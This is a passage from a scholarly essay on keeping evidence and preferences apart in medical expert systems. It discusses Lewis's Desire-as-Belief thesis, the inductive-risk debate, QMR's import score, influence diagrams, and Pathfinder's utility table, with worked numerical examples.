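It also raises the question of when influence is acceptable. The financial planner neither bullied his client nor deceived him. An advertiser can change what people buy by less respectable means and then cite their purchases as proof that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse this case with their division between planner and reward function. After the change, the buyers could be rational people with a new preference, or people who still have their old preference but no longer act in line with it. Both descriptions fit everything the buyers do. The difference matters a great deal for advice, because a system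 that aims to satisfy preferences, and gives even slight weight to the first description, may have reason to give people preferences that are easy to satisfy.

### Evidence about what is good

A moral realist could reply, more boldly, that there may be evidence for true value judgments, as there is for other truths. A system could then collect evidence about whether hearing loss is worse than three weeks in hospital, and the patient's opinion would be one piece of that evidence.

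This evidence can guide action only if beliefs about what is good are connected to preferences. The simplest connection is that a rational person desires a thing exactly as strongly as they believe it is good. The philosopher David Lewis called this the *Desire-as-Belief Thesis* and tried to show that it contradicts the standard theory of how rational people revise their beliefs.

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a university department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend of yours. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe the appointment would be good all things considered. Lewis's opponent says that your belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you voted from a cold desire to hire the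 best candidate. In the 1996 sequel, *Desire as belief II*, Lewis (1999) reads Hume as holding that our actions serve our values according to our degrees of belief. Expected utility treats actions the same way.

His formal argument can be given with small numbers. Let $A$ be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and let $\mathring{A}$ be the proposition that hiring Meane would be good. Write $P$ for degrees of belief and $V$ for degrees of desire, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is

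$$V(A) = P(\mathring{A})$$

Lewis also assumed *invariance*, which is that learning that something is true doesn't change how much one desires it. So the desire for $A$ should be the same before and after learning $A$. The thesis holds at both times, so the belief in $\mathring{A}$ has to be the same at both times too:

$$P(\mathring{A} \mid A) = P(\mathring{A})$$

In other words, whether the department hires Meane must be no evidence about whether hiring Meane would be good. This can be true at first. Suppose you think each has a probability of 1/2 and see no connection between them, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Then a cynical colleague, whom you trust completely, tells you that this department never makes a good appointment. This rules out the combination in which the department hires Meane and doing so is good, and leaves the other three with a probability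 of 1/3 each. Your belief that hiring Meane would be good is now 1/3. If you then learned that the department had hired Meane, that belief would fall to zero. The thesis implies that your desire should also fall from 1/3 to zero, but invariance implies that it should stay at 1/3.

This example takes its form from *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009), which restates Lewis's proof before criticizing it. The colleague's remark isn't illogical, and a rational person should be able to take it in, but nobody can do so by the usual rules and satisfy both conditions. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) points out that loosening the thesis, so that desire only has to be close to belief or proportional to it, doesn't help, because the two can differ widely.

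### Answers to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that it keeps the meaning of "good" fixed while the person's beliefs change. On some theories of value, the meaning changes too. If "hiring Meane is good" means "I approve of hiring Meane", it is a claim about the speaker's attitudes, and the colleague's remark may change which proposition has to match the desire. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since it doesn't make $\mathring{A}$ the proposition that $A$ is *objectively* good. Another familiar problem is that if one person says an appointment is good and another says it isn't, each is describing their own attitudes, so they don't seem to contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit think such people can still have something to argue about, provided they assume they are similar enough that a difference in attitude means one of them has gone wrong.

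Realists may find their version for the word "right" more attractive. Goodness can be the same for everyone, while the right action for a person is the one that, as far as that person can tell, would produce the most goodness. The proof doesn't apply to this version because what is right for a doctor changes with the doctor's evidence, and the doctor can still be mistaken about what is good. But the version covers only how to act on beliefs about goodness, not how to get evidence for them.

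Bradley and List instead describe each possible world by two lists, one of ordinary facts and one of evaluative facts. If a person sees no connection between the lists, learning an ordinary fact never changes their beliefs about what is good. The thesis and invariance are then consistent, as long as we apply them to ordinary propositions, such as "the department hires Meane", and the person learns only ordinary facts. The colleague's remark mixes the two lists, so it falls outside these limits. If a person does see a connection, they argue, there is no reason to expect invariance, because someone who learns that an appointment is probably bad should want it less.

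Other critics attack invariance directly. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis himself was using, in which the desirability of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news of it would be. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a draft of their paper, sets out the reason. For any proposition $B$,

$$V(B)\,P(B) + V(\neg B)\,P(\neg B)$$

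has to equal the value of learning something one already knew for certain, which is conventionally zero. Suppose a patient thinks a cure is 50% likely, and puts the news of a cure at 1 and the news of failure at -1. If the chance of a cure rises to 90% and the gap between the two stays the same, the news of a cure is worth only 0.2, and the news of failure -1.8. At 100% the cure is no longer news and is worth nothing. Desirability in this sense changes with probability, so invariance is false. (The utilities in the two-drug example are different in this respect, since they stay the same however likely an outcome becomes.)

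The thesis has another problem besides invariance. A person may be certain that relieving a headache is good and equally certain that saving a life is good. If desire matches the belief that something is good, this person should desire both equally. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that desire should instead match *expected* goodness, which takes account of how good each thing might be. He argued that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Lewis's side and his opponents should accept it. Stefánsson and Bradley defend a version in which the content of claims about value isn't fixed.

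Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, strengthened Lewis's result but suggested that causal decision theory, which counts only what an action would bring about, might avoid it. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replied that the argument still works for some formulations of causal decision theory, and that the formulation for which it doesn't work is objectionable for other reasons.

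Lewis's result therefore doesn't refute the realist, and finding a way around it wouldn't prove the realist right. As Stefánsson and Bradley explain in their draft, someone who thinks "good" means only "satisfies my considered desires" may also want desires to match beliefs about the good. And claims about value could exist and have a role in the theory even if none were true.

Bradley and List's answer is awkward for anyone who hopes to give an expert system evidence about what is good. In the version that keeps both the thesis and invariance, ordinary facts have no bearing on evaluative ones, so no trial, survey or laboratory test could change the system's estimate of how bad hearing loss is. The realist needs the other version, in which facts and values are connected and invariance fails, but then somebody has to tell the system how they are connected. Suppose a survey finds that most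 people who lost some hearing ten years ago are now content. One builder takes this as strong evidence that hearing loss is a minor harm, while another thinks it mainly shows that people get used to real losses, and barely changes the estimate.

The realist can fairly reply that laboratory results also need background assumptions before they count as evidence for anything. But if two builders disagree about what a laboratory result means for a patient's chances, they can treat more patients and see whose predictions come true. It is much harder to say what observation would settle their disagreement about the survey.

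## Do value judgments also enter the evidence?

Every calculation so far has kept probabilities, such as drug A's 5% risk of hearing loss, separate from utilities. But the researchers who measured that risk had preferences too. If these affected the 5% figure, probabilities and utilities are less separate than they look in the formula. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether researchers' preferences must affect their results.

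### How much evidence is enough?

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) gives the best-known argument that value judgments also enter the evidence. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

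The formula for the treatment threshold also applies here. Suppose selling a poisoned batch of a drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one. The manufacturer should then sell a batch only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.999. If selling faulty buckles is only 4 times as bad as scrapping good ones, the probability that they are sound needs to exceed only 0.8. A probability of 0.95 therefore justifies selling the buckles but not the drug.

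Rudner thought this argument was much stronger than the usual ones because deciding that the evidence is sufficient is part of the scientific work itself. The usual arguments were that scientists choose their problems and that they have human prejudices. Critics could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science, and that good scientists resist their prejudices.

Statistical tests often hide this decision in a convention. A test at the 5% level accepts a 1 in 20 risk of finding an effect when there is none, and Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how medical researchers commonly use these tests to choose treatments. If the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that a new treatment and the existing one work equally well, doctors should keep the existing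 one. Suppose the old drug cures 46 patients out of 100 in a trial and the new one cures 56 out of 100. A standard test at the 5% level would not reject equality, so doctors would keep the old drug, although the trial slightly favours the new one. This procedure treats switching to a drug that is no better as a worse mistake than keeping an inferior one, a judgment that a patient with no attachment to either drug might not share.

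An expert system makes the same kind of decision when it prints a single diagnosis. Under the microscope, Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, can resemble mononucleosis, a benign infection. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) explains that mistaking the cancer for the infection delays treatment and can be fatal, while the opposite mistake leads to painful, unnecessary treatment. The paper treats diagnosis as a decision that requires utilities as well as probabilities, unless the findings leave only one possible disease.

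### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, but should report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who will inject it into children needs to be surer that it is clean than a vet who will inject it into pet monkeys. Suppose the probability that the batch is clean is 0.99, and the doctor needs 0.9999 but the vet only 0.95. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is clean, the doctor may use a vaccine that is too risky for children, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet throws away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because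 it is wrong for everyone who needs less certainty. But if the scientist reports the probability of 0.99, both the doctor and the vet can decide correctly.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.99, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Some philosophers think this leads to an endless regress, with each probability requiring another. Henschen doubts this in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, because assigning a probability to a claim is different from accepting a second claim about that probability. This seems right about people, who can be fairly confident of rain without concluding anything about their own confidence.

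Rudner's point is stronger when someone publishes the probability. The latest version of Pathfinder, the program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, contained more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million. Its builders relied mainly on expert judgment because measuring them all would have taken too much time and money. At some point the builders had to judge the figures good enough for pathologists to use, even if they didn't believe every figure was exact. A builder who was especially worried about missed cancers might have spent longer checking the figures for cancers.

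Jeffrey admitted that his proposal doesn't look much like ordinary science. Physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, without giving their probability. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?*, Levi (1984) took the middle position that scientists do and should accept hypotheses, but can do so without consulting their values. He distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. A doctor may believe that the vaccine is clean and still want another test before injecting a child.

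Levi's position requires a standard for belief that doesn't vary with the practical stakes. Even someone who cares only about the truth has to balance saying more against being wrong less often. "The infection is bacterial" is less likely to be wrong than "the infection is a streptococcus", but also less informative. Henschen suggests that such decisions may involve practical considerations without necessarily involving value judgments. Even so, a doctor about to treat a patient needs to know how probable a streptococcus is, so it isn't enough to be told that the system has concluded the infection is one.

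### Borderline tumours

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they accept or reject a hypothesis, including when they classify their data. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxins, a group of pollutants, for two years and then examined the animals for cancer. Pathologists have classified the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and they counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification meant to make things clearer, but they still disagreed, so they voted. A published account described agreement among four of the seven as a consensus. The new counts led Maine to relax its regulation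 of dioxins.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth malignant will probably make dioxins look more dangerous than they are, and regulation may then cost industry more than it should. Calling them all benign may make dioxins look safer than they are, which could harm public health. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have to weigh them. Researchers often try to avoid the problem by not telling pathologists which animals received the chemical. That didn't fully work in the dioxin study, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups.

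Suppose that 10 of the 50 rats in one group have clear tumours and 8 have borderline growths. The tumour rate is 20% if the borderline growths are benign and 36% if they are malignant. Even if a scientist followed Jeffrey's advice and reported only a probability, that probability would still depend on how the pathologist had classified those 8 rats.

Douglas thinks values should affect only how people handle the risk of error, so she doesn't treat wanting strict regulation as a reason to believe that a growth is cancerous. She supports hiding the doses from pathologists when this prevents them from seeing what they want to see.

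Henschen replies that the risks taken at earlier stages add up to the total uncertainty of the result, so scientists can work with upper and lower bounds. In the invented example, they could report that the tumour rate was between 20% and 36%. Manski describes a more general method, *partial identification*, for finding the range of answers compatible with the data and with assumptions that are easy to defend.

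Suppose a trial gives a new drug to 100 patients, of whom 60 recover, 20 don't, and 20 move away before anyone can find out. The recovery rate is between 60% and 80%. If we assume the missing patients resembled the others, we get exactly 75%, but they may have left because they were well, or because they were still ill and wanted a better hospital. A larger trial won't narrow the range if a fifth of its patients also disappear. Manski criticizes what he calls "incredible certitude", the practice of making exact predictions from assumptions that nobody can properly support. He thinks researchers do it partly because other scientists reward strong findings and the public rewards simple answers.

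If an older drug is known to cure 70% of patients, a range of 60% to 80% for the newer drug doesn't show which is better. A cautious patient might choose the older drug, and an optimistic patient might choose the newer one. Reporting only 75% for the newer drug would have hidden this choice. Ranges don't remove every judgment, though, because one pathologist may regard 8 growths as borderline and another 15, and someone has to decide whose range to report.

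### How far can careful wording go?

In *In defence of the value free ideal*, Betz (2013) proposes careful reporting as a general strategy. He argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings accordingly. He cites the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. A careful report can give a range instead of a probability, or state a condition, as in "if the borderline growths are benign, the tumour rate was 20%". Betz thinks a sufficiently qualified finding can be as certain as the fact that coal burns, so the risk of error no longer matters in practice.

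Heavily qualifying a finding may make it too vague to use. *The tumour rate was between 0% and 100%* is certain to be true but useless to a regulator. Somebody has to decide when a report is cautious enough, and a regulator who needs an answer this month may choose differently from a scientist who fears being wrong. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some criticisms of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She broadens his assumption about the form in which they must report their results, and argues that they can't avoid value judgments in practice.

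The problem is easy to see when a program reports evidence on a coarse scale. Suppose a medical program has to describe each patient's risk of serious illness as "low", "moderate" or "high", and "moderate" begins at 10%. For one patient its best estimate is 9%, but the risk could be anywhere between 6% and 14%. If the program prints "low", the doctor will probably send the patient home. If it prints "moderate", the doctor will order a scan. Always printing the word that matches the best estimate isn't neutral, because it gives no extra weight to missing a serious illness. The program could print all three figures instead, but some doctors may ignore or misunderstand them, and the builder has to decide whether the added precision is worth that risk.

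Machine learning raises similar questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes in which even the best models were not very accurate. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could lead governments to neglect useful tools, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could lead to policies that harm the people they were meant to help. The paper argues that weighing these risks inevitably involves value judgments, even though the contest was carefully designed.

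Philosophers increasingly accept that values have a legitimate role in scientific reasoning. Manski quotes a 2022 article that describes the debate as largely closed, but takes no position himself. Henschen maintains that Rudner and his defenders haven't refuted Jeffrey or Levi. For builders of expert systems, though, whether values have influenced the numbers a particular program uses matters more than whether value-free science is possible in principle.

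### QMR's import score

Value judgments entered the numbers in Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program that helps doctors diagnose more than 600 diseases from about 4,000 possible findings. Heckerman and colleagues describe three kinds of number that QMR uses. The *evoking strength* is the degree to which a disease causes a finding to be present. The *frequency* is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The *import* depends on the finding alone, and is higher when an insignificant disease, such as the common cold, is less likely to be able to cause the finding.

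Evoking strength and frequency are evidential claims, however roughly the experts estimated them. Import is also about what causes what, but to calculate it, someone first has to decide which diseases are insignificant. A cold is insignificant for most people but can be dangerous for a patient with a badly weakened immune system. Mononucleosis is harder to classify. Most patients recover without treatment, but some are exhausted for months, and a student who misses a year's exams may not consider that insignificant.

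Suppose 5 in 100 people with a cold have swollen glands in the neck, and 90 in 100 people with mononucleosis do. (The numbers are invented.) Swollen glands have a high import if we count only colds as insignificant, but a much lower import if we count mononucleosis as insignificant too, even though the frequencies have not changed.

QMR uses import both to score diseases and to suggest what the doctor should look for next, so a judgment about which illnesses matter can affect the order in which it lists diagnoses. A doctor would naturally read the list as a ranking by likelihood. Heckerman and colleagues report a proof that QMR's scoring scheme is equivalent to a simple method of updating probabilities, which makes that reading even more tempting. Unlike the .8 in the tetracycline rule, import isn't attached to any advice about treatment, so an engineer looking for value judgments could easily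 miss it.

The builder can fix this fairly simply by storing the chance that each disease causes each finding and keeping a separate list of the diseases that count as insignificant. The system can then calculate import from the two. Researchers can check the chances, and a doctor whose patient has a weakened immune system can take colds off the list.

### Which outcomes and which groups?

A system's probabilities may all be accurate and still leave out something the patient cares about. If researchers record only whether patients survive, their trial can't show how many lost some hearing. A patient can't assign a useful utility to an outcome that the model omits, and sensitivity analysis won't reveal the omission because there is no number to vary. Choosing what to record comes before the science, as Rudner's critics could point out, but by the time a patient asks for advice, it may be too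 late to record anything else.

Grouping diseases raises the same problem. Pathfinder distinguishes more than 60 diseases, including 25 benign ones and 9 kinds of Hodgkin's disease. Its builders also tested a version whose utilities treated confusing two benign diseases, or two malignant ones, as harmless. With those utilities, there is no reason to distinguish a viral infection from cat-scratch disease, a bacterial infection that antibiotics cure, because both are benign. But a patient who takes antibiotics for several weeks because of that mistake is worse off, if only slightly. If cat-scratch disease has a probability of 0.5 and a viral infection 0.4, a system that merged them would correctly report a 0.9 probability of a benign disease, but a patient deciding whether to take antibiotics needs the separate probabilities.

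Some choices of category are harmless. Pathfinder's experts disagreed about when a certain type of cell was "rare" in a lymph node. One said it meant one to five cells in 4 square centimetres of tissue, and another said one to ten. The four experts discussed such terms to reach agreement, and the main expert decided when they couldn't. Either definition works as long as the experts use it when estimating the probabilities and the pathologists who use the program count the same way.

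The choice of what information to use about each patient can matter more. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease. One model uses a blood test and gives half of the patients a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5. Another uses a scan and gives half of them 0.2 and the other half 0.4. Both models can be *calibrated*, meaning that the probability given to a group of patients matches the proportion of that group who have the disease. Yet the same patient may get 0.5 from the first model and 0.2 from the second. If the treatment threshold is 0.3, that patient would be treated under the first model but not under the second.

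A model that used both tests would usually be better, but the scan may be expensive, or too few patients may have had both. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) concludes that there are no true probabilities for an algorithm to uncover, and that different algorithms suit different goals. It also points out that choices about data and models are often hidden, which makes predictions seem more objective than they are. Some predictions are still better than others, since a badly calibrated model is wrong whatever its builder's goals.

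### Can choices reveal beliefs?

Where data are scarce, a builder may have to use an expert's beliefs as the probabilities, and one way to measure those beliefs is to watch the expert bet. In one of Jeffrey's examples, someone offers odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on, which suggests that they consider thick ice four times as likely as thin ice. But a person of moderate means with the same belief might accept an even bet of \$1 on the ice and sensibly refuse one of \$1,000. Jeffrey compares betting odds to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range.

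Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave this approach its best-known mathematical basis. Savage proved, roughly, that if a person's choices between uncertain prospects meet certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits those choices. But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. If an outcome can be worth more in one state than in another (*state-dependent utility*), many sets of probabilities fit the same choices.

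For example, a woman is about to have an operation, and an insurer offers her contracts whose payout depends on whether it succeeds. She is indifferent between a contract that pays \$100 if it succeeds and one that pays \$100 if it fails. Perhaps she thinks success and failure are equally likely and would value the money equally in either case. Or perhaps she thinks success is 80% likely, but the money would be worth four times as much to her after a failure, because she would have to pay for care.

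| | Chance of success | Scale of utility after success | Chance of failure | Scale of utility after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money is worth the same either way | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Money is worth more after a failure | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Let $v(x)$ be the utility of $x$ dollars before applying either scale. A contract that pays $x$ after success and $y$ after failure has the same expected utility on both explanations:

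$$0.5 \times 1 \times v(x) + 0.5 \times 1 \times v(y) = 0.8 \times 0.625 \times v(x) + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times v(y)$$

She would therefore choose the same contracts on either explanation, however many the insurer offered. Any other chances between 0 and 1 would also fit her choices, with the scales adjusted to match. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that even preferences that meet conditions like Savage's don't determine a unique set of probabilities without this further assumption about utility.

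The difference matters for advice. Suppose her surgeon correctly tells her that the chance of success is 50%. She should want the same contract as before if she already believed that, but if she believed the chance was 80%, she should now want one that pays more after a failure.

As with the patient who overestimated her risk of hearing loss, the remedy is to ask about beliefs and utilities separately. Pathfinder's builders did this by asking their expert how probable each finding was in patients with each disease. To measure his utilities for the most serious outcomes, they asked what risk of immediate death he would accept to be rid of a disease. His answer to the second question is a trade-off, so it doesn't depend on how common he thinks the disease is.

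People may answer questions about probabilities and utilities carelessly, and if Shafer is right, they may partly form a preference while answering. But separate answers at least let a builder compare the probabilities with hospital records and ask the patient again about the utilities, whereas choices alone reveal only the product of the two.

### Separation as a matter of degree

The builder can't promise that the probabilities are free of value judgments, but can keep most of these judgments out and record many of the others. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, states the value-free ideal in a similarly modest form, under which scientists should avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible" in their scientific choices. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers identify social values as separate premises without committing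 to them. Rudner also wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make and thought that ignoring these judgments made science less objective.

How much the remaining judgments matter depends on the decision. In the two-drug example, 5 patients in 100 lose some hearing with drug A. Suppose some of the hearing test results are borderline, so a strict examiner would count 7 in 100 and a lenient one 4. Drug A is better for the music lover only if the figure is below 1.5 in 100, and better for the patient who hates hospitals if it is below 7.5. Whichever examiner is right, drug A is therefore the worse choice for the music lover and the better choice for the other patient, because their utilities differ.

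If the strict examiner had counted 9 in 100, the advice to the patient who hates hospitals would depend on how the examiner classified the borderline results. The system could then describe what people with borderline results can and can't hear, and ask whether the patient would mind hearing like that.

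## How have builders kept evidence and preferences apart?

To build a system that gives advice without hiding someone's preferences in its rules, a builder needs to keep those preferences somewhere else. The most direct way is to store probabilities in one part of the system and utilities in another, so that the builder can change either without changing the other. An influence diagram shows both, separately, in a single picture.

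### A separate node for values

In *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s, Howard and Matheson (2005) remark that mathematics is a poor way to communicate with most people, who have no training in it. Their diagrams are meant for people to read and for computers to calculate with. Henrion and colleagues draw one for a patient with heart disease who may have bypass surgery and can first have an angiogram, an image of the arteries.

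| Shape | What it stands for | Examples in the heart diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | A decision | Whether to have the angiogram; whether to have surgery |
| Circle | An uncertain fact | Coronary artery disease; a heart attack; years of life remaining |
| Double circle | A quantity that follows exactly from others | Cost, the sum of the bills for the test, the surgery and any hospital stay after a heart attack |
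| Diamond | The patient's preferences | Value, which combines life-years, life quality and cost |

An arrow into a circle means that the circle's probabilities depend on whatever the arrow comes from. The years remaining depend on whether the patient has a heart attack and on whether they have surgery, because the operation can kill. An arrow into a rectangle shows what the patient will know when making that decision. Before deciding whether to have surgery, the patient knows whether they have chest pain and, if they had the angiogram, what it showed.

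For another patient with the same disease and test results, only the diamond in the diagram may need to change. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring cost, that 3 in 100 patients die during surgery and the rest live ten more years without pain, while patients who refuse surgery live ten more years with chest pain. If each year counts equally, surgery is worth 9.7 pain-free years on average. A patient who would give up two years of life to be rid of the pain values the ten painful years at 8 pain-free years and should have the operation, while one who would give up only five weeks values them at about 9.9 and should refuse it. The break-even point is a little under four months. Henrion and colleagues include what trade-off between freedom from pain and years of life would make surgery worthwhile among the questions the diagram can be used to answer.

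A builder can draw the arrows in an influence diagram before choosing any numbers. A doctor who sees no arrow from pain to the diamond-shaped utility node, either directly or through quality of life, can object before anyone spends time measuring utilities.

If the diagram omits a long convalescence, someone who dreads one needs a new circle for it, with its own probabilities, as well as a new diamond. Preferences can also end up in the other nodes. "Life quality", for example, has its own node outside the diamond. If its scale runs from 0 to 10 and gives the same score to constant mild pain and being unable to climb stairs, somebody has already weighed one against the other, and replacing the diamond won't remove that judgment.

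To fill in the diamond, the analyst lists what matters to the patient, puts each item on a scale whose steps are equally important, and finds a formula that combines them. The list mustn't leave out anything important or count anything twice. For example, if "heart attack" had its own arrow to the diamond, the formula might count its harm both there and in the lost years of life. The formula also has to reflect the patient's attitude to risk, since many people prefer a guaranteed \$500 to an even chance of \$1,000 or nothing. Analysts usually ask about the same preference in several ways to check the answers.

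Decision analysts traditionally did all this for one decision at a time, but an expert system has to serve many people with different problems. Holtzman's prototype RACHEL, which gave advice on infertility, used rules to build an influence diagram for each case from the available information and the preferences of the people concerned. The rules determined only what the diagram included, and the recommendation came from analysing the finished diagram, whereas MYCIN's rules selected a drug directly.

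Outside medicine, the values in an influence diagram can be easier to specify. Jensen and Jensen (2013, first published in 1996) describe MIDAS, which uses such a diagram to recommend when to spray a crop against powdery mildew, a leaf fungus, and how much fungicide to use. A farmer who cares mainly about profit can take most of the values from a price list.

### Pathfinder's table of utilities

Pathfinder needed many more preferences. It covers 62 lymph node diseases, and a pathologist examining a tissue sample can diagnose any of them, whichever one the patient has. Heckerman and colleagues write $u(d_j, d_k)$ for the utility of having disease $d_j$ and being diagnosed with $d_k$. A full table has 62 × 62 = 3,844 entries. Each depends on how long the patient is likely to live, the pain of the disease and its treatment, the distress to the patient and family, and the expense.

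Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease hardly matters, while mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis can be fatal. The table needs a single scale for both errors, because a decision may involve weighing a likely small loss against an unlikely large one.

Earlier attempts to put money and the risk of death on one scale led to absurd results. Suppose someone would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for \$1,000. If payment rises in proportion to risk, the same person should agree to certain death for \$10 million. In 1980 Howard proposed a model in which money and risk are proportional only when the risk is small, typically below 1 in 1,000, and in which no amount of money is enough above some level of risk. He used a unit called the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

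Pathfinder's builders asked their main expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, how much he would pay to avoid various risks of death. His median answer came to \$20 per micromort, in 1988 dollars. They could then ask about minor outcomes in money. If he would pay \$100 to avoid taking antibiotics for two weeks, that was equivalent to 5 micromorts, so the utility of taking them was

$$1 - 0.000005 = 0.999995$$

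For grave outcomes, the builders asked Nathwani what risk of death he would accept to escape them. He imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease but a pathologist had diagnosed mononucleosis. A magic pill would cure him with probability $1 - p$ or kill him, immediately and painlessly, with probability $p$. He named the $p$ at which he would be indifferent between taking the pill and staying as he was. The utility of his situation was $1 - p$, so an answer of 0.6, for example, would have given a utility of 0.4.

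The six decimal places in 0.999995 make the figure look more exact than it is. The builders had asked about risks between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000, then applied the result to risks of a few in a million. In Howard's model, price is typically proportional to risk only up to a limit, and the risks they asked about were at or above it. Even within that range, Nathwani's answers fitted a single price only to within a factor of 2. \$100 is equivalent to 10 micromorts at \$10 per micromort, but to 2.5 at \$40.

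This could change a decision. Heckerman and colleagues mention that a patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of syphilis may still want antibiotics. If taking them is as bad as 5 micromorts, they are worth taking when untreated syphilis is at least as bad as a 0.5% risk of death. With the other two prices, the threshold is 1% or 0.25%.

The scale also cannot represent an outcome that a patient considers worse than death, because it runs from 0 for immediate, painless death to 1 for good health.

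### Why Pathfinder doesn't choose a diagnosis

Suppose a pathologist thinks a patient has mononucleosis with probability 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease with probability 0.1. The patient can start treatment for Hodgkin's disease now or wait for clearer signs. Waiting is dangerous if it is Hodgkin's disease, but the treatment is highly invasive. Heckerman and colleagues, who raise this case, say the choice depends on how the patient feels about the possible outcomes. Here are some invented utilities for a stoical patient.

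| The patient has | Diagnosis of mononucleosis | Diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Hodgkin's disease | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The expected utility of each diagnosis is:

$$EU(\text{mononucleosis}) = 0.9 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.94$$
$$EU(\text{Hodgkin's}) = 0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.85 = 0.967$$

Hodgkin's disease is the better diagnosis for this patient. A patient who dreads the treatment might give unnecessary treatment a utility of 0.90 instead of 0.98. The expected utility of diagnosing Hodgkin's disease then falls to 0.895, and mononucleosis becomes the better diagnosis.

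The program would therefore diagnose the stoical patient with Hodgkin's disease, although mononucleosis is nine times as likely. That is sensible if "diagnosis" means "treat the patient as if they had this disease". But pathologists write "the patient has disease X" in their reports, and a surgeon who read the program's diagnosis that way would badly misjudge the evidence.

Heckerman and colleagues found that Pathfinder's choice of diagnosis could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's. They could have measured each patient's utilities, but thought this would be extremely slow and expensive. Instead, they made the program list the possible diseases with their probabilities, without recommending a diagnosis. They hoped this would encourage pathologists to express their own uncertainty as probabilities, and that eventually the patient and all the doctors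 involved would work from a shared model of the decision. In the meantime, doctors had to combine these probabilities with the patient's wishes on their own.

The builders kept the table of utilities in the program. They said it should in principle reflect the patient's preferences, since a pathologist only provides information. In practice they treated Nathwani as a representative patient, because he knew what happens after many correct and incorrect diagnoses. That knowledge makes his answers better informed, but someone who has spent years looking at missed cancers may also fear them more than most patients do.

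### Deciding what to examine next

Pathfinder uses the table to recommend which feature of the tissue to examine next. The first version of the program, which consisted of rules, did this badly. It asked questions in a fixed order, many of them irrelevant to the diseases still in contention, and this frustrated the expert. The later versions calculate what each feature would be worth:

1. Find the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, given what the pathologist has seen so far.
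2. For each possible result of examining the feature, find the best diagnosis given that result, and how much better it is than the original one.
3. Average these gains, weighting each by the probability of the result, and subtract the cost of examining the feature.

The program recommends the feature with the highest net gain, or suggests stopping if no feature has a net gain above zero. It evaluates features one at a time because there are over 130, and each additional feature more than doubles the number of possible strategies. This shortcut can miss two features that are useful only together, but Heckerman and colleagues report that their expert was almost always impressed by the program's questions.

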